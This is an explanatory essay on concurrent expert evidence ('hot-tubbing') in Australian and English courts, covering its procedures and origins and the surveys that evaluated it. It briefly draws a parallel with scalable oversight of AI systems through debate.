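# Joint expert testimony in courts as a model for AI oversight

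## How joint expert testimony works and what problem it addresses

Joint expert testimony is a way for a court to hear expert witnesses who disagree. Each side hires its own expert. The two experts meet before the trial, usually without lawyers, and sign a statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial they give evidence together, one disputed issue at a time, and can respond to each other directly. Lawyers call this joint session concurrent evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing. It began in Australian tribunals, and English courts now use it in disputes ranging from building defects to medical treatment.

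### The expert dilemma

A court hears an expert because the judge or jury lacks some knowledge needed to decide the case. When two experts disagree, this lack of knowledge also makes it hard to choose between them. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1901 that jurors must decide between statements "founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own", and that their unfitness for that task is the whole reason for having experts. Saks (2023) calls this the expert dilemma. He lists the law's usual tools against misleading experts (the oath, cross-examination, an opposing expert, and a court-appointed expert) and regards falling back on "credibility" as closer to an illusion than a solution.

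Some sceptics hold that a non-expert can never justifiably prefer one expert to another, a view Ribeiro examines in *No Need to Toss a Coin*. If they are right, no courtroom procedure can do much to help a judge choose between experts, so joint testimony makes sense only if they are at least partly wrong. A judge who cannot assess soil mechanics may still be able to see that one engineer has no answer to the other's objection, or that the two would agree if they started from the same facts.

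A lay judge, in the broad sense, is anyone who must decide a question without the expertise of those giving evidence on it. This now includes people who rely on AI systems. A user may not know enough about chemistry or a large body of code to check a model's answer, but still has to decide whether to trust it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise more capable AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists debate, in which AI models argue before a weaker judge, as one approach, but warns that it might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Like a court, an overseer can put the same question to more than one expert.

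### Sequential testimony

Courts traditionally hear experts one at a time. The claimant presents a whole case first, including an expert who answers questions from the claimant's lawyer, then is cross-examined by the other side's lawyer, then answers a few more questions from the claimant's lawyer. The defendant's expert goes through the same steps only afterwards. *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), a study by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on the civil courts, reports that a modified version of this order has existed in England for more than forty years. Experts in the same field appear one straight after the other, for example the two engineers and then the two accountants. Each expert still appears alone and covers every issue before stepping down.

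In *Using the "Hot Tub"* (2017), Rares, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, writes that the second expert may testify days or weeks after the first, with a mass of other evidence in between, so the judge has to compare the second expert's answers with a memory of the first's. The seriousness of this problem varies by court. The Civil Justice Council reports gaps of several months in New South Wales, where trials could break off and resume, but says that English trials seldom have large gaps.

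A more general weakness is that an expert can answer only what counsel asks, and counsel may not understand the subject. Rares retells how the barrister Norman Birkett opened his cross-examination of a fire assessor by asking for the coefficient of expansion of brass. The witness floundered and his evidence collapsed. Yet the question has no single answer, because the coefficient depends on the proportions of copper and zinc. A second engineer in the witness box could have pointed that out immediately.

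Parties can also choose experts for their favourable opinions. The nineteenth-century English judge Sir George Jessel recalled a case from his time as a barrister in which his solicitor consulted 68 experts to find one who supported the client. The court did not know about the other 67. Even experts who weren't chosen for their opinions may come to favour the side that pays them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. In a 1999 survey of Australian judges that Rares cites, 35 per cent named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence, and another 35 per cent named the way lawyers present or test it.

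Sequential testimony can also make two experts seem to disagree when they do not. Rares describes a case about whether a financial adviser had properly assessed the risk that clients would lose their homes. One expert included the family home in the portfolio and the other left it out, which looked like a professional disagreement. When they testified together, it became clear that one was assessing the overall risk of all the client's assets, while the other was assessing how likely the investments were to force a sale of the house. After that, they largely agreed on the analysis.

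### From separate reports to joint questioning

Suppose a wall of a house has cracked. The owner sues a builder who dug a trench next door, and hires an engineer who blames the trench. The builder hires an engineer who blames a large tree whose roots have dried out the clay under the house.

Each engineer first writes a separate report. In England, the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* requires expert evidence to be given in a written report unless the court directs otherwise. The accompanying practice direction requires each expert to set out the facts and instructions behind the opinion, name whoever carried out any test, and summarise the range of opinion where one exists. The owner's engineer therefore records an instruction that the crack appeared in May, a month after the digging began. The builder's engineer was instructed that the crack was already there the previous autumn.

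The next step is conferral, in which the experts meet. Under the Ministry of Justice's direction, the meeting is meant to narrow the issues, not to settle the case. Lawyers attend only if the court orders it or everyone agrees, and they should not normally intervene. The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) forbids lawyers to encourage an expert not to agree, and its code of conduct obliges the experts to try to reach agreement. The meeting is also fairly private. McClellan explains in *Concurrent evidence* that in New South Wales nobody may refer at the hearing to what the experts said there unless the parties consent. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences*, the experts' drafts are kept from the lawyers. These rules probably exist so that an expert can try out a concession without having it quoted back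 in cross-examination.

The experts then write and sign a joint statement, which Australian courts call a joint report. They need no permission from the parties to sign it. The English direction asks for the points of agreement, the points of disagreement with short reasons, any step that might resolve what is left, and any further issue that nobody had raised. An expert whose opinion has changed significantly must add a note explaining why. For the wall, the statement might look like this:

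| Question | Owner's engineer | Builder's engineer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far has the corner of the house dropped? | 15 mm | 15 mm | Agreed |
| How deep are the foundations? | 1 metre, from the house plans | 1 metre, from the house plans | Agreed |
| If the crack was there before the digging, did the trench start it? | No | No | Agreed; the date of the crack is a matter for other witnesses |
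| Did the trench let the ground under the corner move? | Yes; the supports were too far apart for this clay | No; the supports held | Disputed |
| Why is the clay under the corner dry? | An ordinary dry summer, whose effect at that depth is too slight to move a wall | The tree, which has dried the clay enough to shrink it | Disputed; measuring the corner over a wet winter would help, since clay that swells again should lift it |

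The third row asks when the crack appeared. Neighbours and old photographs can settle that, and neither engineer has any special knowledge of it, so the experts no longer need to address it. Rares reports that conferral sometimes ends the expert dispute in this way, because each expert accepts the other's opinion once they share the same assumptions.

The last two rows become the agenda for the trial. The court may write the agenda or approve one the parties have agreed on. Under the English direction, it should be based on the disagreements in the joint statement.

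At the hearing, both engineers take the oath and the judge asks each in turn about the first item. The judge may invite one to comment on the other's answer or question the other directly. Suppose the owner's engineer repeats that the clay is dry because the summer was dry. The builder's engineer might ask why a sample taken the same day from the far end of the garden, away from the tree, was wet. McClellan, a former chief judge in New South Wales and a leading advocate of the method, says that experts often ask each other incisive questions that would not have occurred to counsel. Rares also expects straighter answers, because each expert knows that the colleague in the next seat can immediately expose a bad one.

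Counsel then question the experts. Under the English direction, their questions are meant to test an opinion, clarify it, or bring out something the discussion missed. (The 2013 version also included a remark that full cross-examination was generally unnecessary, which the current text omits.) The judge may then summarise both positions and ask the experts to correct the summary.

Conferral and joint testimony are separate steps, and a court can use one without the other. The Civil Justice Council notes that English courts generally direct experts to meet and write a joint statement whether or not they will testify together, while Australian courts typically pair the two. This makes comparisons harder, because if joint testimony seems to work well in an Australian court, the meeting before it may be part of the reason.

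### Who asks the questions

Courts run the oral part in several ways, and the terms for them have changed. The Civil Justice Council used "concurrent expert evidence" for every form in which the experts take the oath together. A rule change the following year, described in HSF Kramer's *new provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017), limited the term to hot-tub sessions.

In back-to-back examination, counsel question the owner's engineer about the trench supports, then the builder's engineer about the same supports, and only then move on to the clay. The court can compare the two answers without a long gap between them, but the lawyers still ask the questions.

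Judge-led joint examination is hot-tubbing in the strict sense, as in the wall example above. It gives counsel less control over the questioning. But the judge has no more engineering expertise than counsel, who at least prepared with an engineer's help. A hurried or badly briefed judge may miss the question that matters. The Civil Justice Council worried most that parties might not get enough opportunity to test the opposing expert, especially where a judge wrongly treats a point as agreed.

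In practice, courts often mix joint testimony with conventional questioning. In a 2015 English case about life-sustaining treatment for a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis, counsel questioned one doctor in the witness box while the other doctors could disagree from their seats. Edmond (2009), in *Merton and the Hot Tub*, found that most of the Australian sessions he observed began with an open discussion, often with the judge presiding, after which the lawyers took back control and cross-examined much as usual.

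The "teach-in" instead gives the judge some of the missing knowledge before the trial. In a 2016 patent case, a neutral scientific adviser spent a day teaching Mr Justice Birss about five technical topics. She did not know the specific issues in dispute, and the parties received the materials afterwards. The case settled, but Birss wrote that without her he would have needed much more reading time. Another English judge, David Waksman, suggested to the Civil Justice Council that the parties' own experts could do the teaching if they kept to the technical background. In the wall case, that would mean an afternoon on how clay shrinks and how builders support a trench, with no mention of the house.

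### Four things it might improve

Supporters credit joint expert testimony with several benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's guidelines mention less partisan experts, more precise and accurate evidence, quicker resolution of issues and less risk of misunderstanding. Four possible benefits each need their own evidence: shorter hearings, a judge who understands the dispute better, more impartial experts, and more accurate decisions.

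Saved hearing time is the easiest benefit to observe. The Civil Justice Council quotes the judge in a 2011 English case about the care of a disabled child, who reported that the expert evidence took under four hours when it might have filled two days. The two days are an estimate, since nobody heard the same case with the experts testifying separately. Better understanding is harder to establish, because a judge may find the evidence clearer without understanding it better, and only a comprehension test would show the difference. To show that experts became more impartial, a researcher would need to know how far their opinions leaned toward the side that hired them and whether that lean shrank. Measuring accuracy requires an independent way of knowing the right answer, which a court almost never has.

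Suppose the wall's original builders ignored the plans and stopped digging at half a metre. At that depth, an ordinary dry summer could crack the wall even without the trench or the tree. The two engineers may be fair-minded, the hearing may take a single morning, and the judge may follow every word about trench supports and tree roots. The judgment will still be wrong, because the depth of the foundations was on the list of agreed points and nobody asked about it.

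## The Australian tribunals where the practice began

Australian judges were trying joint testimony in particular cases long before any court had rules for it. Edmond traces the technique to experiments in the 1970s, and more than one person has claimed credit for it. Garry Downes, a federal judge and president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, mentioned an "unseemly debate" over whether Justice Lockhart devised it, or Justice Gzell while still a barrister, or somebody else (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006). He declined to join in. De Villiers (2016), in *Accessibility to Law*, finds the first use of the nickname "hot tub" in a 1985 insurance case in New South Wales. Downes's tribunal, which reviewed federal government decisions on matters such as injury compensation and veterans' pensions, later coined "concurrent evidence" as a more dignified name.

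Australian judges had good reason to experiment. By the late 1980s most of the country had in effect abolished the civil jury, so the judge who ran a hearing usually also had to choose between the experts, without sharing their expertise. American judges often kept weak expert evidence from juries, while Australian judges tended to admit it and decide afterwards how much weight it deserved. Australian judges therefore had more to gain from hearing the evidence in a form they could follow.

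### Four economists before the Trade Practices Tribunal

One of the earliest descriptions of a joint session comes from *Re Queensland Independent Wholesalers*, a decision reported in 1995 that Edmond quotes at length. Lockhart, sitting in the Trade Practices Tribunal, wanted to remove the experts "from the adversary process as far as possible". Four economists had supplied written statements, and he postponed their oral evidence until every other witness had finished.

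The economists then took the oath one after another, and each explained their opinion on the issues the evidence had raised. Next, each commented on the opinions of the other three. Counsel then cross-examined them. They could question the economists one at a time, as in an ordinary trial, or take one subject at a time and question any or all of the four about it. Re-examination followed the same pattern.

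All this took three and a half hours, less than an hour per economist. Lockhart reported that the evidence had helped the tribunal, but did not say how long the usual method would have taken.

The postponement may have mattered as much as the joint session. An economist might have written a statement assuming that two wholesalers competed for the same shops, and a later witness might have shown that they did not. The economist could then explain how much of the opinion still held, and the other three could immediately agree or object.

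Lockhart did not describe the economists meeting before the hearing, writing a joint statement or questioning one another. These practices became common later, so the joint session seems to be older than the meeting that now usually comes before it.

### The worry about bias

Concern about partisan experts helped turn an occasional experiment into policy. Lord Woolf, who led an inquiry into English civil justice, complained in 1995 that experts had become "hired guns", and Australian judges took up his complaint. They could cite a 1999 survey by Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby, in which 35 per cent of judges named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence. Downes (2004) writes in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal* that more than a quarter of the judges said they had encountered bias, which ranged from an unwitting lack of neutrality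 to open partisanship.

Edmond criticised the survey in a 2005 article, *Judging Surveys*. In a 2009 article, he argues that "partisanship" and "adversarial bias" are imprecise terms, which people apply selectively to experts they already want to discount. A judge answering a survey question about bias has to decide whether a witness who refused to change position was being loyal to the client or to a sincerely held opinion, and two judges could watch the same witness and answer differently. The 35 per cent is therefore good evidence that judges were worried about bias, but much weaker evidence of how biased experts' opinions actually were.

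Some judges were less worried. Downes (2006), in *The Use of Expert Witnesses in Court and International Arbitration Processes*, drew on 32 years of examining experts as a barrister and four of listening to them as a judge. He thought very few deliberately shaped their evidence to suit a client, and that "when they do, this emerges". This is weak reassurance, because he could not have known about any bias that never emerged.

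His account of honest disagreement is more persuasive. Experts may belong to different schools, as Freudian and non-Freudian psychiatrists do. They may have worked in different settings, so that an animal behaviourist who has spent a career in zoos sees elephants differently from one who has studied them in the wild. Two doctors may have heard different histories from the same patient. Or experts may apply the same knowledge to the same facts and still disagree. He retold a case from the retired judge Hal Sperling that depended on whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Two experts looked at the same X-ray, and one thought the substance was obviously there while the other saw only normal variation.

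Sperling belonged to a law reform commission that favoured a different remedy, in which the court would often hear only one expert on a subject. Downes objected that in the X-ray case either of the two experts could have been the one chosen, so the choice would have decided the case. The judge would also have had nothing to test the expert's answer against. Joint testimony gives the judge both opinions and is meant to make them easier to compare.

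### Codes of conduct

Australian courts also tried to change what experts thought their job was. The Federal Court amended its rules in 1998 to make joint sessions easier to hold, and issued guidelines for experts the same year. Under these guidelines, as Downes describes them, an expert is not an advocate for a party and has an overriding duty to assist the court, not the person paying. The Supreme Court of New South Wales introduced joint conferences for professional negligence cases in 1999, wrote them into its rules in 2000, and adopted a similar code.

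Edmond reports that by 2009, experts in most Australian jurisdictions had to sign a declaration in every case that they would comply with such a code. Under these codes, the owner's engineer in the dispute about the cracked wall would have to list the assumptions and tests behind the opinion, as English experts must. If the opinion needed a winter of further measurements, the engineer would have to disclose that it was inconclusive. The engineer would also have to refuse any instruction to avoid agreement with the other side's engineer.

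These duties are hard to enforce. Suppose the owner's engineer will not accept at the meeting that the tree had anything to do with the crack. That might be loyalty to the owner or a considered opinion, and Edmond points out that a judge often lacks the technical knowledge to tell which. The reforms also included little guidance for judges on what sanction should follow a breach. Edmond concludes that the codes' value is mainly symbolic.

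They also do not affect how the parties choose their experts. One expert Edmond interviewed described telling clients at the outset whether the material supported their case, and quite often it did not. That is honest, but a disappointed client can go to another expert, as Jessel's solicitor did 67 times, and the one who eventually appears in court may sign the declaration truthfully. Edmond suspects that the reforms could even make selection worse, because lawyers who cannot attend the experts' meeting have more reason to hire someone who will not concede anything there.

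Reputation may impose some discipline that the codes do not. One barrister said that everyone, including judges, knew which experts were hired guns. He would refuse to go to court with one because nobody would value the opinion. Another barrister said he had never really found any.

### What the judges claimed, and on what evidence

Senior judges promoted joint testimony in speeches and articles through the early 2000s, and Edmond reproduces many of their arguments. McClellan made the boldest claim about time, telling a conference in 2005 that evidence which might once have needed several days could now be heard in half the time, or as little as 20 per cent of it. He also thought that watching the experts talk to each other made it much easier for a judge to decide which one to accept. Peter Heerey of the Federal Court wrote in 2004 that seating a witness beside a respected colleague, away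 from the party's camp, "tends to reduce the level of partisanship". Downes likewise expected experts to behave less like adversaries when they confronted each other.

Published cases do include time savings as large as McClellan's. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's hearing on the boundaries of the Coonawarra wine region involved a very large number of parties and was initially expected to last six months. Downes reports that it took five weeks, about a fifth as long. In a Western Australian planning case that Edmond cites, the traffic engineers finished in under a day, and the tribunal thought they would have needed a week or more in most courts. In another, a hearing that might have taken two weeks took the equivalent of one day.

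All three comparisons are between a real hearing and an estimate of one that never took place. An estimate for a case with dozens of disputed points may be far too long, and in the last example the tribunal had also used other case-management techniques. The people who wrote these decisions had also usually chosen the method and run the session. Edmond adds that judges are among the main beneficiaries of the reforms, which shorten their hearings and give them more control over the evidence. Their reports could still be accurate, but their stake in the reforms is a reason to want independent figures.

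Still, joint sessions could plausibly save a lot of time in large cases. If sixteen experts testify separately, counsel may have to introduce the same issue sixteen times. In a joint session counsel introduce it once, and an expert who agrees with the previous answer can endorse it. In 2005 Downes heard a case with sixteen experts, about a plan by the Melbourne and Sydney zoos to import eight Asian elephants. The experts finished their evidence in four days, some of it by video link and telephone. Two of them, the head of wildlife at a British animal-welfare charity and the director of an association of zoos, could confer only by telephone, but they produced a document of several pages listing where they agreed and disagreed.

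A shorter hearing can still cost the parties more. If four experts testified separately for two hours each, they would use eight hours of court time, and the parties would pay for eight hours of testimony. A joint session that covered the same ground in five hours would save the court three, but all four experts would be present throughout, so the parties would pay for twenty. They would also pay for the meeting and the joint statement. One expert told Edmond that while the court's costs may have fallen, those of the expert's own clients had risen by 150 per cent. This is one person's figure, with no accounts to support it, but McClellan's percentages leave out these costs.

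Heerey's claim about partisanship has less support. Edmond notes that in a conventional trial the opposing experts often sit in the courtroom anyway, and have each other's reports and the transcripts. Joint testimony moves them a few yards and lets them reply in the same session instead of a day or a week later. He doubts this would change their behaviour much. In 2007 and 2008 he conducted more than fifty interviews in New South Wales with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff, and some of them give his doubts some support. One barrister said that experts in a joint session were more likely to ask each other for a pencil than to point out a mistake. One expert thought it inappropriate to challenge a colleague's beliefs at all.

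Other experts liked joint testimony because they considered some of their opponents incompetent and welcomed the chance to expose them in public. The judges had not promoted the practice for this reason. Such exposure might help a judge considerably, but it differs from the cooperative spirit in which McClellan and Heerey expected partisanship to fade.

Edmond was more willing to accept that joint testimony helps a judge understand the evidence, partly because experts can explain themselves at length in their own words. He thought this benefit was likely as long as counsel could still cross-examine vigorously, but he did not think it guaranteed a more accurate decision.

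### The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's evaluation

The tribunal ran a study in its New South Wales registry to replace anecdote with data, finishing in November 2005. In his 2004 paper, Downes explained that joint sessions in the Federal Court dealt with leading-edge controversies in big cases. His tribunal wanted to know whether they also worked in ordinary cases, such as a dispute between two orthopaedic surgeons about an injured back.

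Joint testimony required both parties to have lawyers and at least one expert each. The tribunal member in charge then decided whether the case was suitable, considering whether the experts were addressing the same issues, came from similar disciplines and had similar levels of expertise. The parties could object, but the member made the final decision. On the day of the hearing, the experts arrived early enough to confer. After taking the oath, each expert briefly explained their opinion, questioned the other without the lawyers intervening, and summed up. The lawyers then asked any remaining questions.

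Members filled in one form explaining why they had or had not chosen joint testimony, and another after the case ended. The tribunal also asked lawyers and experts to rate their satisfaction, the quality of the evidence and the fairness of the process.

By the end of January 2004 the tribunal had held about 30 joint hearings. Downes published interim results from 26 members' responses:

| Question | Members' answers, out of 26 |
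|---|---|
| Satisfaction with joint testimony in the case | 18 very satisfied, 8 satisfied |
| Length of the hearing | 8 shorter, 17 the same, 1 longer |
| Time the experts needed | 10 less, 14 about the same, 2 more |
| Was it easier to compare the experts? | 24 yes |
| Did it improve decision-making? | 24 yes |
| Was the expert evidence more objective? | 21 yes |
| Was the expert evidence of better quality? | 19 yes |
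| Was the decision easier to write? | 17 yes |

The time savings were much smaller than in McClellan's figures. Most members thought the hearing had taken as long as it would have anyway, and where the experts needed less time, the saving was at most about two hours. This fits the explanation that joint testimony saves time by removing repeated questions, since a case with one doctor on each side has little repetition to remove. In one of the two cases where the experts took longer, counsel seem to have covered the same material again with conventional questions after the joint discussion.

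The members' answers about understanding are much more favourable. Every member said that joint testimony let the experts comment on the facts as they had come out at the hearing, where a doctor might otherwise rely on notes from a consultation months earlier. Members also said that it identified the points of contention and made technical issues easier to follow. These are credible reports of the members' experience, but the tribunal did not test their comprehension or check their decisions against any independent answer.

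The design was a weak test of partisanship. Some members had chosen joint testimony because they expected it to make the evidence more objective, and the same members later judged whether it had. They could not know what the doctors would have said if they had testified separately. A stronger test would have been to assign half of all suitable cases at random to conventional hearings and ask someone who did not know which method had been used to rate the experts' opinions.

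The choice of cases also limits what the results can show. Members gave reasons for rejecting joint testimony in 32 cases. The most common reason, given in ten cases, was that the experts had unequal levels of expertise. Members also mentioned the risk that one expert might dominate. The favourable ratings therefore come largely from pairs of experts who were fairly evenly matched.

At least 37 of the cases that members chose for joint testimony ended before it took place, mostly in settlements. Two members believed the prospect of a joint session had encouraged the parties to settle. One of them also noted that the medical opinions in the case were similar, which could explain the settlement just as well.

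A July paper from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) reports that the finished study considered close to 200 cases and that almost 50 were heard with joint testimony. All but one concerned medical evidence about workers' compensation or veterans' entitlements. The tribunal concluded that the method had significant benefits for decision-making and, in most cases, did not lengthen the hearing. This is a far more modest result than cutting hearing time by four-fifths. Members, lawyers and experts were generally satisfied, but some participants raised concerns, which the tribunal promised to address in guidelines.

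### The experts' view from Western Australia

The State Administrative Tribunal of Western Australia decides planning, building and many other disputes, often for people without lawyers. De Villiers, a member of the tribunal, later interviewed experts who had appeared there between 2005 and 2015. Fifty-three of the 63 he invited took part.

Ninety-six per cent of respondents called conferral helpful or extremely helpful for finding areas of agreement and reducing the issues. Experts described joint testimony as "less bruising" and "less hostile" than appearing alone, and generally felt that seniority and gender had little influence during the conferral meetings. A senior lawyer who also took part thought that conferral often cut hearing time by half or more. Only 32 per cent of respondents said that it might help to settle a case, perhaps because the tribunal tells experts that they are there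 to clarify their evidence, not to negotiate.

Edmond had heard more mixed views in New South Wales, where experts liked the joint sessions but were less sure about the meetings. One called the meetings "incredibly important", while another called the process "absolutely hideous". Differences in the two studies' place, date or method might explain the contrast. Western Australia's tribunal can appoint someone to chair a conferral, which De Villiers thinks helps with large egos and complicated agendas. His interviewees may also have been reluctant to criticise a tribunal before which they expected to appear again, especially when speaking to one of its members. Experts might also have enjoyed a process they thought was unfair to their clients.

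These results are also hard to apply to a lay judge, because the Western Australian tribunal often includes builders, architects, engineers or doctors among those deciding a case. Ninety-one per cent of respondents saw it as an advantage to have a specialist in their field on the tribunal, and many said that the tribunal asked better questions than counsel, who sometimes did not understand the technical language. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal also had specialist members. Part of the apparent success of joint testimony in these tribunals may therefore come from members who already knew what to ask.

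Specialist members may rely on knowledge that neither expert has had a chance to challenge. In a 2014 case about a doctor's duties, the Western Australian Court of Appeal held that the tribunal could not rely on its members' opinions without first putting them to the witnesses. A judge who sits without specialist members has to prepare beforehand. De Villiers quotes the judge James Allsop, who warned that a judge must be "very familiar with the technical issues" to take part in a joint session, and that the session may not be the best way to learn them.

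### Present practice in Australia and abroad

Conferral and joint testimony are now ordinary parts of Australian civil procedure, though the details vary. The Federal Court's 2016 practice note covers both. In Western Australia, the State Administrative Tribunal's *Expert Conferrals* sets out standard procedures for experts to confer, write a joint report and testify together. Spillane (2013) writes in *Conferral of Experts in the State Administrative Tribunal* that a party there needs the tribunal's permission to present evidence that contradicts an agreed point. The signed statement therefore limits the evidence parties can freely present at the hearing, which gives some weight to Edmond's worry about what experts might agree in private.

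Actual sessions can be less orderly than the rules suggest. In Hearsay's *How often do Courts hear expert evidence concurrently?*, two consultants from the firm KordaMentha compared ten joint sessions in seven jurisdictions. Some had no joint report, and where there was one, counsel did not always question the experts about it. The experts usually had little warning of what form the session would take. Many practitioners also have limited experience of the method. KordaMentha's *Concurrent Evidence Practices* (2021) reports on a survey of barristers, judges, experts and other lawyers, conducted with the Australian Bar Association. Over 60 per cent of respondents had taken part in fewer than ten joint sessions, although most had spent more than 15 years in their current role.

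Other countries have adopted the practice to different degrees. Edmond found that New Zealand's higher courts were using it selectively by 2009. English judges began a formal pilot in Manchester in 2010. In Canada, the Ontario Energy Board can require experts for different parties to appear as a panel, answer the board's questions and comment on each other's views. A few US federal judges have tried joint sessions, mainly when sitting without a jury. International arbitrators, who also decide cases without juries, often call the method witness conferencing.

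## The English pilot and the 2016 survey

English judges took up joint testimony largely in the hope of saving money. In 2009 Sir Rupert Jackson, a Court of Appeal judge, was reviewing the cost of civil litigation and asked judges in New South Wales about the method, who told him it saved time and costs. In *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, Jackson (2016) recalls that practitioners and a major litigation funder there also recommended it, and that he watched a DVD re-enacting a case in which four experts testified together. He proposed a trial in England, limited to cases where the parties, experts, lawyers and judge all consented.

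Jackson wanted the pilot to show which types of case suited joint testimony, what costs it saved, and whether the parties and their advisers felt that each side's case got proper consideration. He did not ask for any check on whether judges reached better decisions.

### The Manchester pilot

The pilot began in June 2010 in Manchester's specialist courts for construction and commercial disputes. Judges chose suitable cases and invited the parties to take part. Hazel Genn, a professor at University College London, evaluated the results by sending questionnaires to the judges, lawyers and experts.

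The parties in about 18 cases agreed to take part in the pilot, but when Genn published her interim report in January 2012, only three had reached trial and most of the others had settled. The guidelines also advised against joint testimony where anyone doubted an expert's credibility or independence, according to HSF Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012). The pilot therefore could not show how well the method works when an expert slants testimony to favor the side that is paying.

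*The heat is on* (Pamplin, 2012) describes the three trials, which were about whether vehicles supplied under a contract were fit for their purpose, what had damaged a cargo in transit, and the exact position of a property boundary. Most participants found the joint sessions efficient and said they made the experts easier to compare. The judge in the boundary case thought the session had saved as much as half the court time, but he saw no saving in costs because the parties had already spent the money.

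In the vehicle case, the judge and the winning side's solicitor thought the session tested the evidence more rigorously than ordinary cross-examination, but the losing side's solicitor and both barristers did not. These opinions are weak evidence about rigour, because the solicitors were divided by who had won and the barristers had given up part of their usual job.

There were so few trials that every questionnaire mattered. Only one expert from the vehicle case replied, and he answered only some of the questions. He had been giving evidence for more than 40 years and liked being able to explain a disagreement directly to the judge, instead of relying on counsel to put it to the other expert. Genn reported that neither expert in the boundary case had replied, but one of them, the surveyor John Seed, told Pamplin that he had returned his questionnaire.

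Genn acknowledged that she had too little data for firm conclusions, but still recommended letting judges order joint testimony. She cited the favourable questionnaires and the number of parties who had agreed to try the method. The New Law Journal later called it curious that she backed a rule change on such slim evidence. The parties' agreement shows that lawyers found the idea acceptable in advance, but a case that settles before trial provides no evidence about how the joint session would have gone.

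The rule followed in April 2013, when a new paragraph of the practice direction on experts allowed judges to order experts from similar disciplines to testify together at any stage of a case. Judges no longer needed the parties' consent, although all the pilot's evidence came from parties who had consented. David Waksman, the judge who oversaw the pilot, still thought it wise to obtain consent.

### The Civil Justice Council's survey

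Three years later, the Civil Justice Council wanted to know how the new rule was working and why courts seemed to use it rarely. It sent a questionnaire to about 50 judges. It reached lawyers through blogs, an article and a conference talk, and experts mainly through their professional organisations. Fourteen judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts responded.

The Council asked them whether joint testimony had achieved four aims better than other ways of hearing experts. Half of the 14 judges had never ordered it, and one of the other seven did not answer these questions, so the judges' percentages come from six people. This table gives the number who said yes:

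| Aim | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving hearing time | 6 of 6 (100%) | 18 of 32 (56%) | 37 of 51 (73%) |
| Saving the parties' costs | 2 of 6 (33%) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 23 of 51 (45%) |
| Improving the quality of expert evidence | 5 of 6 (83%) | 27 of 32 (84%) | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| Helping the court decide disputed expert issues | 6 of 6 (100%) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 36 of 51 (71%) |

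The Council rounds the experts' figure for quality up to 60 per cent in its main text. One judge changing their mind would have moved any of the judges' figures by 17 percentage points.

In a 2011 lecture, Jackson set out four objectives for joint testimony. It should be quicker and more focused than hearing experts in sequence. Experts should find it easier, and give their evidence better and sometimes more impartially. Judges should find complex technical evidence easier to understand. Joint testimony should also save significant trial time and cost.

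### Time and cost

The survey gives fairly good support to the claim that joint testimony saves hearing time. The Council went further and concluded that it "undoubtedly" does, although 13 of the 32 lawyers said that it had not. Some of the disagreement is probably because some experts also went through full cross-examination, as reported by five of the 14 lawyers who saw no time saving or could not tell. Adding a joint session to the ordinary procedure is more likely to lengthen a hearing than to shorten it.

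Individual judges gave the Council estimates of the time saved. In *Streetmap v Google*, a competition case about online maps, Mr Justice Roth heard two economists together in one day and thought their evidence would otherwise have taken two days. In *Fluor v ZPMC*, a dispute about steel piles for an offshore wind farm, Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart heard experts from three disciplines in three days, where he would have expected five.

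In the wind farm case, however, the judge had also set time limits. He allowed each discipline two hours of joint questioning, four hours of cross-examination, and then another hour and a half of joint questioning to identify the real points in dispute. Limiting cross-examination to four hours could have shortened an ordinary hearing too, so the joint sessions may account for only part of the time saved.

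Far fewer respondents thought that the parties had saved money. The Council called this counter-intuitive, but there are several plausible explanations. Nicola Cohen of the Academy of Experts, a professional body, pointed out that barristers still have to prepare their cross-examination. They cannot know beforehand which questions the judge will ask or leave to them. Roth also thought that a complex joint session effectively required a transcript, because a judge cannot take proper notes while leading the questioning. The Council found that a daily transcript cost about £800 to £850 for the transcriber alone. As in Australia, each side may also be paying its expert to sit through the other expert's answers.

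Jackson still expected savings, because trial time is the most expensive part of litigation. But the judges and practitioners he consulted in 2016 rarely gave him cost figures.

Joint testimony could save much more if the prospect of it persuaded parties to settle, as two members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had suspected. No lawyer in the Council's survey reported such a settlement, but the Council mainly sought people who had experienced a joint session, so it may have missed lawyers whose cases settled beforehand.

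### Quality and impartiality

Twenty-nine of 50 experts said joint testimony let them express their views better, and several lawyers noticed that experts gave fuller and less guarded answers. One lawyer thought this was because experts felt the tribunal was asking for their help, whereas they felt under attack in cross-examination.

Experts were less convinced than lawyers or judges that the quality of the evidence had improved. Their doubts deserve some weight, because they were the only group generally qualified to judge the technical content. A judge or lawyer may call evidence better because it is clearer, even if it leaves out something important. One expert who thought that quality had generally improved added that direct comparison made some witnesses' evidence worse.

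When the Council asked experts whether experts gave evidence more neutrally, 22 said yes, 21 said no and seven could not tell. It put this question only to experts, who were in effect assessing themselves and their opponents. One expert said that experts became more reasonable when they faced each other. A lawyer saw the opposite risk, that an expert in a less formal session might start to act as the party's advocate. Both effects may be real and partly offset each other. The answers give little support to the Australian judges' expectation that partisanship would fade once experts sat side by side.

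### Understanding and accuracy

Jackson's third objective concerned how well judges understand expert evidence, but the Council did not ask the judges about this directly. It asked the experts whether their evidence had been more intelligible to the court, and 31 of 50 said that it had. This is weak evidence, because people can easily overestimate how well a listener followed their explanation. The closest evidence from the judges is that all six said joint testimony had helped them decide disputed issues.

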